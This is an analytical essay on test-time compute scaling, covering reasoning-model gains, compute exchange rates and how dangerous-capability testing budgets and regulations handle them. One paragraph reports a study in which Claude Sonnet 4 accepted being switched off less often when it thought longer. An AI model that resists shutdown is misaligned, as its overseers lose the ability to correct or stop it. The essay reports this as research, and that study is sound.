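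In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where accuracy falls as a model thinks longer. In the simplest task, they told the model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. They varied the length of thinking both by setting a budget and by letting the model answer each question five times without one, then comparing its shorter answers with its longer ones.

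Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on the fruit question with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when it thought for longer. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions, but only when it chose its own thinking length. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, although it also wrote less, and it had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One such question mentioned a room of people and the odds of a shared birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Several models tried to solve the birthday problem instead of answering "one".

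Models failed in other ways on other tasks. When asked to predict students' grades from data on their habits, Opus 4 at first relied mainly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With more thinking it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. In their longest answers to logic puzzles with many clues, models tended to second-guess sound deductions and test every possibility, even though the largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 tokens.

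Part of the drop in accuracy is probably reverse causation. When a model chooses how long to think, confusion makes its runs longer, so the longer runs are less accurate because the model was confused. Gema and colleagues found larger drops on the logic puzzles when the model chose its own length than when they set the budget, which fits this explanation. But Opus 4 also got worse on the fruit question when they increased its budget, so the extra thinking itself must have caused some of the drop there.

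The researchers designed the tasks to find such failures, and they saw little or no drop on standard arithmetic tests. Their result shows that accuracy can fall with more thinking, not that it usually does. The models are from 2025, but Anthropic's more recent warning about overthinking at the top effort setting of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

On multiple-choice questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 chose answers that accepted it 60% of the time with little thinking and 47% of the time with a lot. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and most other safety questions showed no clear trend in any model. Still, Sonnet 4's shift shows that a model can behave differently on a larger budget, which was one of the doubts about using large budgets as a safe preview.

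### Finding the end of the line

Nobody has published a measurement of how much thinking a current model can do on a broad set of hard tasks before its accuracy stops rising with the logarithm of that thinking. Existing studies suggest what such a measurement would need.

Isolating the effect of thinking would require running one model through the whole range of budgets with the same method, tools and rules for submitting answers. Comparing different models at different budgets, as the MIRI study does, mixes the effect of thinking with the effect of training. Ord asks developers to plot new and old models over overlapping budgets, next to curves for brute force and people, so that a steeper slope would be visible. Researchers would also have to score both the final answer and the best one, and run separate tests with and without a checker.

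The test would need many tasks at every level of difficulty, including some that no model has solved. If there is a gap in the difficulties, as in the invented test with two easy problems and two very hard ones, accuracy can stay nearly flat while the budget grows tenfold and then rise again. Inferring a plateau from the last doubling of the budget would then be a mistake. It would be safer to require a flat curve over at least a hundredfold increase in the budget.

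It would also need many runs per task. If a model fails a task five times out of five, its true success rate $p$ could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. No finite number of failures proves that $p$ is zero. Even after 10,000 failures in a row, $p$ could be as high as 0.03%, and a developer able to pay for 100,000 attempts might still succeed.

The cost of measuring the curve grows in proportion to the highest token limit tested. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so ten runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. A tenfold increase in the limit would raise that to something like $100,000, and a hundredfold increase to $1 million. An AI company could afford that, but most academics could not.

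Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to predict the rest of a curve with less compute, at least for repeated attempts. They estimate how success rates are distributed across the problems in a test, including how many problems are too hard to show any success in the sample, and calculate from that how the average will grow. On artificial data where the exponent of the power law was known, this method recovered it with two to four orders of magnitude less compute than the usual method of fitting a line to the average. The method assumes that the hardest problems continue the pattern of the merely hard ones. In a small sample, tasks that the model can't do at all would look the same as tasks that it solves once in a million tries.

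## Whether the first reasoning models were themselves a jump

The missing-piece view predicts that, at the same test-time compute, a model trained to use long chains of thought will far outscore one that wasn't. The only case so far is the move from ordinary chat models to reasoning models in late 2024. Scores rose a lot, but so did the computation behind each answer, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of training by including gains from the extra computation.

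### What training added at a fixed length

Separating the two effects requires scores for both a reasoning model and the model it started from. Which model o1 started from is a guess, so Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He assumed that it started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

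He plotted the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens it wrote, and got a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. The older model's score falls slightly below that line. The vertical gap at the older model's length is how much training improved the score without any extra thinking. The rest of the gain comes from chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

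| Test | Points gained at the same length | Points gained from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| A mock version of the AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A gap of four to nine points at equal length is much smaller than the missing-piece view would suggest. But the comparison is at the older model's length, which leaves little room to deliberate. Ord didn't test how Claude 3.5 Sonnet does when it has to write 30 times as much. If it gained nothing, as in the experiment where a model wrote rows of dots, the gap at the longer length would be the whole 24 to 49 points. Training would then have made the extra length useful, and the extra length would have produced most of the gain. In that case, the step would be small at the older model's length and large at 30 times that length.

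Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, had earlier compared the same two models and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. It attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with thinking switched off to training. But even in that mode, the model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain attributed to training also comes from longer output.

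All of this rests on one pair of models from one company. Ord says it would be more important to learn how the split changes between generations of reasoning models, but outsiders can't easily measure this because each release also includes improvements unrelated to reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that a gain should count as coming from test-time compute only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same work. An agent that uses 30 times as many tokens on a job that takes a person 30 times as long hasn't become more expensive relative to the person. This objection doesn't apply to Ord's split, since both models answered the same exam questions. Later models take on longer tasks, so their rising token use is much weaker evidence that the pattern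 continued.

### A cheap start

Ord has also compared the returns to reinforcement learning with the returns to thinking, using the two plots from the o1 announcement. He estimates that each plot covers a roughly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy on the AIME rises from about 20% to 80% with more thinking, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning. The second line is half as steep, so matching the effect of 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A chart from the o3 launch fits this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

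Even with returns this poor, reinforcement learning can produce quick gains if it starts from very little compute. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1% to the total training compute of o1 and 10% to that of o3, so the tenfold increase between them adds little to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

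Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The final o3 used ten times as much compute for reasoning training as o1 and came out four months later. At that pace, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. Ord expected about one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

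If this is right, the first reasoning models improved by a method that developers could use only once. We should then expect a step, or a short burst of fast progress, followed by a slowdown. By late 2026 there was enough data to look for the slowdown.

### The equivalent in ordinary scaling

Epoch also estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the point on the curve where the score equals o1's, and divided the compute at that point by the compute GPT-4o had used. On GPQA, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of ten. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

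If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of ten equals about 1.7 years of ordinary scaling, and the top of the range equals 3.3 years. These figures are rough. They include the effect of longer thinking, so they change with the thinking budget, and Epoch warns that it ignored other improvements in pre-training, which probably makes its estimate too low.

The gain was broad but uneven. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection, but it raised scores on most of the others by more than five percentage points. Models gained little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. They gained most in mathematics, perhaps because a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train on them.

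### The size of the step in years

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. In the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the last record before o1, in June 2024. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6 and took the record.

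The last record was 0.23 years old, so AI Impacts' formula gives

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{136.6 - 130.0}{r} - 0.23.$$

The answer depends on the pace $r$, and there are several defensible choices.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 | 2 years |
| Epoch's line through all non-reasoning records to February 2025 | 6.4 | 10 months |
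| Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 8.3 | 7 months |
| Records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February to June 2024) | 11.4 | 4 months |

The slowest baseline starts at GPT-4, which was well ahead of everything before it, so progress over the following year looks slow. The 8.3 figure comes from an earlier edition of the index that goes back to late 2021 and includes the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The last row covers only four months, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

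None of the choices produces a jump near AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. To reach it on the slowest baseline, o1-mini would have needed about 161 points, which no model scored until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The jump is larger if the full version of o1 counts as part of the same step. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, nearly four years ahead of the slowest trend and one year ahead of the 8.3-point trend.

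Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so its gain could equal anywhere from nine months to 2.4 years of progress on the slowest baseline. The scale is also partly a modelling choice. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. A different but equally reasonable scale could stretch or shrink the 6.6 points.

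Non-reasoning models also caught up with the first reasoning models fairly soon. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained with much more compute, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini came out. But the full version of o1, released ten weeks before GPT-4.5, scored five points higher.

### Two puzzle tests

Results on ARC-AGI were very different. In the original version of this test, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said in December 2024 that the best scores had taken four years to climb from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's budget limits, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

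Few people would count o3's rise from 5% to 75.7% on ARC-AGI among the larger discontinuities in the history of technology, though a naive use of AI Impacts' formula would. At the old rate of 1.25 points a year, the rise should have taken 57 years. But that rate was low because ARC-AGI's designers had looked for puzzles that language models couldn't do, and a score near zero is little evidence of how close the models were to succeeding. The leap resembles the rises from zero that AI Impacts leaves out. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on many of the test's public practice puzzles.

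Most of the jump had already happened at the smaller budget, though even there the model did far more thinking than GPT-4o. Increasing the budget 172-fold added only 11.8 points, or about 5 for each factor of ten, partly because there wasn't much left to gain.

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, moved even faster. Its puzzles are interactive environments, and people can solve all of them. In the 2026 paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize put the best score of any leading model at about 0.5%. It measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September, on the harness that it uses to compare models. (A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task.)

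This leap can't have come from adding deliberation, because the models that scored below 1% in March were already reasoning models. Perhaps they still lacked some other ability, such as exploring an unfamiliar environment efficiently. The missing-piece argument would then apply to that ability, although a weaker version came first and scored 30% in July. Because the test is new, there is also no earlier trend for calculating how many years of progress the jump represents.

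On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% on another ARC Prize harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The 37-point difference came from software around the same model. This is a good example of the kind of overhang in which a new method unlocks abilities an existing model already has, since anyone who saw only the lower score would have thought a third of the test was still beyond Astra.

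On broader measures, progress over those six months looks ordinary. The index record was 158.6 in March 2026, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. That is a pace of about 15 points a year, close to the index's pace since 2024. Scores on a test where models start near zero can therefore rise sharply while overall ability improves at its usual rate.

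### Did progress speed up?

A small step can still matter if faster progress follows it, and scores on the index did start to rise faster. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. But its best estimate for the date of the change was 8 April 2024, five months before o1. Even the end of the 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is too early for o1 to be the cause.

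There are two reasons to doubt that date. First, Epoch required its two lines to meet at the break, so the fit could not represent a sudden step. If the record stepped up in September 2024 and then rose faster, connected lines would have to bend earlier to reach the higher level in time. Second, Epoch's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day of o1's release, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. Extended backwards, the two lines cross around February 2024, although nothing special happened then if the step came in September.

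The other reason is a problem with the date of one of the 17 record scores behind the April estimate. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 is dated May 2024, but Epoch's newer edition separates two versions of that model and gives 127.2 to the one from May and 132.7 to the one from September. Moving the high score to September would probably shift the estimated break closer to o1.

However, progress in non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024. In the newer data, their top score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points in the next twelve months. Epoch's single trend line of about 6 points a year for these models averages a flat year and a fast one. Reasoning models may have indirectly caused part of the fast year's gains, since developers can train ordinary models on their output. DeepSeek, for example, partly trained its V3 model on text from an early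 version of R1. But that can't explain the gains in the first half of 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted data it hadn't seen. For the index, a collection of mathematics tests and METR's time horizons, the best predictions came from a pair of lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The second line began with a one-off jump and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether there was a sharp break.

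A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update, from January 2026, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Epoch looked for a break in METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after o1. That timing fits the reasoning explanation much better than April does.

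A fourth measure showed no acceleration. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight trend line fit its results best. Epoch suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

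Reasoning models probably caused a good part of the speed-up in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and less of it elsewhere. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers used more test-time compute and far more reinforcement learning, and they trained models to write out their thinking. The index can't separate the effects of these changes.

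### The slowdown that hasn't come

If the first gains came from a limited supply of inexpensive improvements, progress should have slowed by 2026, when reinforcement learning would have become a large part of training costs. Instead, the record score rose almost linearly, at 14 points a year, from September 2024 to June 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. Extending Epoch's earlier trend line to that month gives 168.

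Six points equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, but the true lead may be smaller because scores shift by a couple of points between editions. Epoch gave an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, 164 points in September, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166 in October. Epoch has also rebuilt the index on a new statistical model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents as a way to estimate uncertainty better.

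Ord's reading of the o1 charts could still be right, because something else may have made up for the expected slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data, suggests that it might be the use of AI in AI research. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

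Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and that its index favours tasks with easily checked answers. Both problems also affect estimates of the 2024 step.

A single step can be hard to tell from a change of slope when only released models are visible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out because they continue the faster climb. The public record of o1 has the same limitation. OpenAI's training plot shows accuracy rising smoothly through a series of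 partly trained versions, but the public saw only the last of them.

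## Whether a large budget today shows what the next model will do

Gradualists argue that running today's model with a large test-time compute budget gives warning of what the next model will do. The value of that warning depends on how far extra test-time compute can substitute for extra training, whether it can do so for the abilities people worry about, and whether anyone pays to run the test.

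### The exchange rate

Suppose that a model's score rises with the logarithm of both kinds of compute. With $T$ for training compute and $C$ for test-time compute,

$$S = a\log_{10} T + b\log_{10} C + k,$$

where $a$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training adds, $b$ is the number that a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds, and $k$ depends on the test. If the next model has $m$ times the training compute, today's model matches it with a budget $x$ times larger when $b\log_{10}x = a\log_{10}m$, so

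$$x = m^{a/b}.$$

The exchange rate, $a/b$, is how many orders of magnitude of test-time compute give the same gain as a tenfold increase in training compute. At a rate of 1.4, training a model with 100 times more compute gives the same gain as multiplying the test-time budget by $100^{1.4}$, or about 630.

The formula also converts a budget into warning time. At Aschenbrenner's pace of one order of magnitude of progress a year, a tester who uses 630 times the usual compute today would see roughly what an ordinary query will do after a hundredfold gain, in two years. If the exchange rate were 2, so that matching each tenfold gain took a hundred times the compute, the same test would show only what an ordinary query will do in 1.4 years.

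### Where the estimates come from

The cleanest measurement comes from the board-game experiment that Aschenbrenner used. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero looks ahead by searching a tree of possible moves, so Jones varied its test-time compute by changing the size of the tree, from 1 position to 512. On the largest board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. At that rate, nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude of test-time compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, a hundredfold increase in training compute replaces about 225 times as much test-time compute.

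Jones had expected test-time compute to be a much weaker substitute for training compute than it was. His explanation is that training has to improve play in every position that might come up, while thinking during a game has to improve it only in the current position.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared five techniques for trading training compute against test-time compute, including tree search, repeated attempts and chain of thought. For most language tasks, they expected one to two orders of magnitude more test-time compute to save about one order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, two to three more would save about two. Where a computer can easily check answers, as in programming and formal proofs, five or six more would save three or four. They wrote before reasoning models existed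 and had too little data on chain of thought, the technique those models depend on, to say how far the tradeoff extends for it.

They also reran the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between test-time and training compute changes with the level of play. Weak programs needed 1.6 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to save one order of magnitude of training compute. Near perfect play, they needed only about 0.7 (1.1 orders saved 1.6), because a bigger network alone couldn't reach perfection and search became essential. At perfect play, no further trade was possible.

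Ord has used a rounder figure of 1,000 times the test-time compute to match 100 times the training compute. He credits Jones and Epoch AI, which published Villalobos and Atkinson's work. Jones's number works out to 225 times, so 1,000 is the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for reasoning tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is the only one here that uses reasoning models. He gives a rate of 1.4 on GPQA, but the rate works out to a little under 1.2 from his own token counts.

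| Estimate | Basis | Rate | Budget that matches 100 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex programs | 1.2 | 225 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, reasoning tasks | Judgement from five techniques | 1 to 1.5 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked answers | Repeated attempts at programming and proofs | 1.25 to 2 | 300 to 10,000 times |
| Ord | The two sources above | 1.5 | 1,000 times |
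| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | Published GPQA scores | 1.4 | 630 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | The same scores | 1.2 | 210 times |

All of these rates lie between 1 and 2, but that range is wide because the rate is an exponent. Matching a hundredfold difference takes 100 times the budget at a rate of 1 and 10,000 times at a rate of 2. The estimates also aren't independent, since three of the six rest at least partly on the same Hex data or on one another.

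The last two rows are in tokens, and a bigger model uses more compute per token. By a rule of thumb in Villalobos and Atkinson, the compute for one answer grows as the square root of training compute, so a model with ten times the training compute would use about three times as much per token. The factor of 14 in Ruiloba Portilla's token counts would then be a factor of between four and five in compute. Developers now train smaller models for longer, which narrows the difference in compute per token. Of the two open OpenAI models he compared, the larger had nine times the training compute but used only 1.4 times as many weights for each token. A tester can use the token figures as they are to decide how far to raise a token limit, but would have to adjust them for compute per token to compare the preview with the next model's answer.

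### Where the formula breaks

The exchange rate varies by task because $b$ does. In the large-budget experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, a tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.1 on HealthBench's medical conversations. If a tenfold increase in training were worth 10 points on each, the rates would be 0.85, 1.7 and 100. No affordable budget would then show how the next model will do on HealthBench, although that model might well do better on it.

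Noam Brown explains the pattern with two examples. A person who doesn't know when Abraham Lincoln was born, and can't look it up, will do no better after a week of thought than after five seconds. But given enough time, anyone can solve a Sudoku puzzle by trying random numbers and checking them against the rules. Most tasks lie somewhere in between. Training adds both knowledge and reasoning skill, and a large budget mostly previews the gains in reasoning. This limit matters more for biological weapons, where part of the danger is knowledge that a model either has or lacks, than for breaking into computers, where an attacker gets immediate feedback on every attempt.

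If today's model stops improving at $P$ times the usual budget, it can preview a model with at most $P^{b/a}$ times the training compute. At a rate of 1.4, a plateau at ten times the usual budget previews a model with only five times the training compute, and a plateau at 1,000 times previews one with 140 times. Villalobos and Atkinson expected most techniques to save no more than about one order of magnitude of training compute, and combinations to save two or three at most. In the rerun of the Hex experiment, extra test-time compute stopped helping before it could make up for a hundredfold difference in training.

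A tester who gives today's model 630 times its usual budget learns what the next model will do at its ordinary budget. But the next model's budget can be raised too. To learn what it will do with 1,000 times its ordinary budget, the tester would have to give today's model 630,000 times its usual budget. This assumes that the two models' curves of score against budget are parallel, and on some tests they aren't. On the test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla's larger model gained five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. Suppose the smaller model gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in budget, the larger gains 20, and the larger starts 10 points ahead. The smaller model then needs 2.5 orders of magnitude more budget to match the larger one at its ordinary budget, and 7.5 to match it after the larger model's budget has risen tenfold.

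Results on single tasks are also direct evidence against the formula. If a new model were equivalent to the old one with several hundred times the budget, it should need far fewer tokens to solve the tasks on which the old model used the most. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mostly solved harder tasks and didn't consistently save tokens. The newer models' greater reliability does save some, since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success and one that succeeds a tenth of the time needs ten, but that saving is fivefold, far less than 630-fold. AISI mentions another case, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens on Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch. It made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

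A large test-time budget today probably does show what the next model will do on tasks that today's model sometimes solves and a machine can check, and it should reach about one generation ahead. Villalobos and Atkinson reached much the same view in 2023. They thought that extra test-time compute could sometimes simulate a model trained with 100 times more compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and suggested that safety researchers use it to anticipate what would later become available at scale.

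### Comparing models at equal budgets

Noam Brown argued in an essay of June 2026 that the way the industry measures its models hides this information, and he explained the argument on the technology podcast No Priors, in *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). When a company releases a model, it publishes a grid with one score per model per benchmark. In the grid for GPT-5.5, the model scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks, and people doubted that it was much of an improvement. He says the doubts lasted a few hours, until people had tried it. At its maximum setting, GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5, so the grid compared the two at very different budgets. He says the improvement was substantial at equal thinking time.

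By the formula, on a test where $b$ is 10 points, a new model that uses a third of the old one's tokens loses almost five points in the grid. The same mistake can also inflate a model's score, as when a company runs its model five times and submits the best answer. Noam Brown works for OpenAI, and the correction he recommends makes an OpenAI release look better. But McFadyen and colleagues, who have no model to sell, also recommend comparing generations over the same range of budgets.

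He says that letting every model think until it stopped improving worked in 2022, when models couldn't think productively for long. With a reasonable scaffold, meaning software that splits up the work and keeps the model going, GPT-5.5 can now think for weeks before its score on some benchmarks levels off. Developers release a new model every two or three months, so a model's successor may arrive before anyone finds its limit. He concludes that nobody knows the ceiling of any current model. He would either fix a budget for each benchmark or plot the score against the compute, which Noam Brown also proposed in a conference talk.

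OpenAI isn't looking very hard for the ceiling either. He says the company discourages its mathematicians and physicists from spending all their time running its models on open problems, because it would rather they built better models. He gives an example where somebody could have looked and didn't. Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in 2026, on a budget he calls "dirt cheap". People then got the same disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, by asking it to list approaches and steering it along a promising one. He guesses that a general-purpose scaffold could have found it without help for between $1,000 and $100,000.

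The preview argument predicts this kind of result. But the people who got the answer from GPT-5.5 knew that the conjecture was false, and they could recognise a promising route when the model listed it. Someone testing the model in advance would not have known that the conjecture was false or which route was promising, and would have had to pay for the same run on many open problems. At $100,000 each, a thousand problems would cost $100 million.

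### Projecting from a small budget

Most AI companies wrote their policies for testing new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, when extra test-time compute achieved little. GPT-3 could do hardly more with $10 million than with $10. A current model can do much more with $10,000 than with $10, and more again with $10 million, but Noam Brown says the policies mostly don't specify which of these budgets a test should use. Few criminals could spend $10 million on one task, but a government easily could.

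Raising the budget from $10 to $10 million is an increase of six orders of magnitude. At an exchange rate of 1.4, this would equal a 19,000-fold increase in training compute, far more than anyone expects from the next few generations of models. Performance on most tasks must plateau somewhere in that range, and the tester has to find out where without paying for the whole range.

He suggests testing up to an affordable budget and projecting the curve upwards. The curves AISI has measured, up to 100 million tokens, rise steadily without sudden jumps, which makes projection plausible. He adds that little research has been done on such projection and recommends it as a topic for academics. AISI also lists it as an open question and says it is working on methods.

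AISI's results on computer security illustrate such a projection. A 20-fold increase in budget, to 50 million tokens, took the best models from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour ones, a factor of 7. If another 20-fold increase had the same effect, a model with a billion tokens could do tasks of nearly 100 hours. The projection differs between models, since the same increase in budget lengthened one recent model's tasks only sixfold, from 40 minutes to 4 hours. An evaluator could check the projection directly, because a billion-token run would cost about $200 at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for 50 million tokens.

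Projection has worked in a simpler setting. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a curve that, on logarithmic axes, consists of straight segments joined by smooth bends. When fitted to part of Jones's data on a Hex program with varying amounts of search, the curve accurately predicted the rest. But perfect play in Hex is exactly defined, and the sizes of Jones's search trees all fall within three orders of magnitude. Forecasts for language models have to cover longer ranges, and nobody knows in advance where the next bend is.

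### Deep Think and the missing card

These questions become awkward at a release, as with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that makes the Gemini 3 model reason for longer. Google promised in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* to give the mode to safety testers before subscribers. It then released the mode without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and safety tests.

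Noam Brown's argument implies that one defence of the release is partly right, namely that Deep Think is an existing model with a larger budget, so the model's existing card covers it. If ability depends on the budget, a mode like Deep Think isn't a new model, and outsiders could get part of the same effect by running the ordinary model many times and choosing the best answer. But then the tests of the ordinary model should have covered budgets of that size from the start, and a separate card for each expensive mode wouldn't fix that underlying problem.

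Another weakness in the defence is that the upgraded Deep Think may have run on a newer model than the one Google had already documented. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded mode as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed it in February 2026. Google and OpenAI had both been late with documentation before. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had published no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April 2025, a week after promising one, and that OpenAI's card for Deep Research, which also uses a great deal of test-time compute, came weeks after its launch.

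Google did test Deep Think for its next model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a full safety evaluation focused on that mode, which found the model below the company's alert thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. An earlier model had already passed the alert threshold for computer attacks, so Google tested that ability with and without Deep Think. Taking cost into account, the model did considerably worse with the mode on. It did no better even at "high levels of inference", which the card doesn't quantify in tokens or dollars. This seems to conflict with AISI's steady gains in computer security, but AISI gave agents more tokens for acting and trying again, whereas Deep Think uses compute to think longer.

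Google's framework also depends on this kind of forecast. It sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, and if a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels therefore has to be larger than the progress made between tests. A user who raises the compute budget a thousandfold could close that gap without a new model. At a rate of 1.4 and Aschenbrenner's pace, a thousandfold increase equals two years of progress, unless the model plateaus first.

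### What the rules ask for

European law comes closest to addressing test budgets. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has signatories recognise that assessing a model's risks should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the computing resources available when people use it. This wording is softer than Ord's description of the code as requiring developers to account for test-time compute, and it gives no figure. A company and a regulator could disagree about whether spending $10 million on one task is reasonably foreseeable.

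CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is also voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The larger problem is which models the rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and this puts extra duties on its developer. A California law combines a $10^{26}$ threshold with a revenue test, and a US executive order, since revoked, also used $10^{26}$. Training compute was a convenient proxy because developers can estimate it before they start and it used to track ability closely.

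Ord objects that a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, using 10,000 times as much test-time compute, might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$, an exchange rate of 1.33. Somebody who wanted dangerous help would need that budget only for a few tasks, so the price could be manageable. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, gives a real example. DeepSeek's R1 took about $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train and still matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. At a rate of 1.4, R1 would need only about four times the test-time compute to match a similar model trained at the EU threshold.

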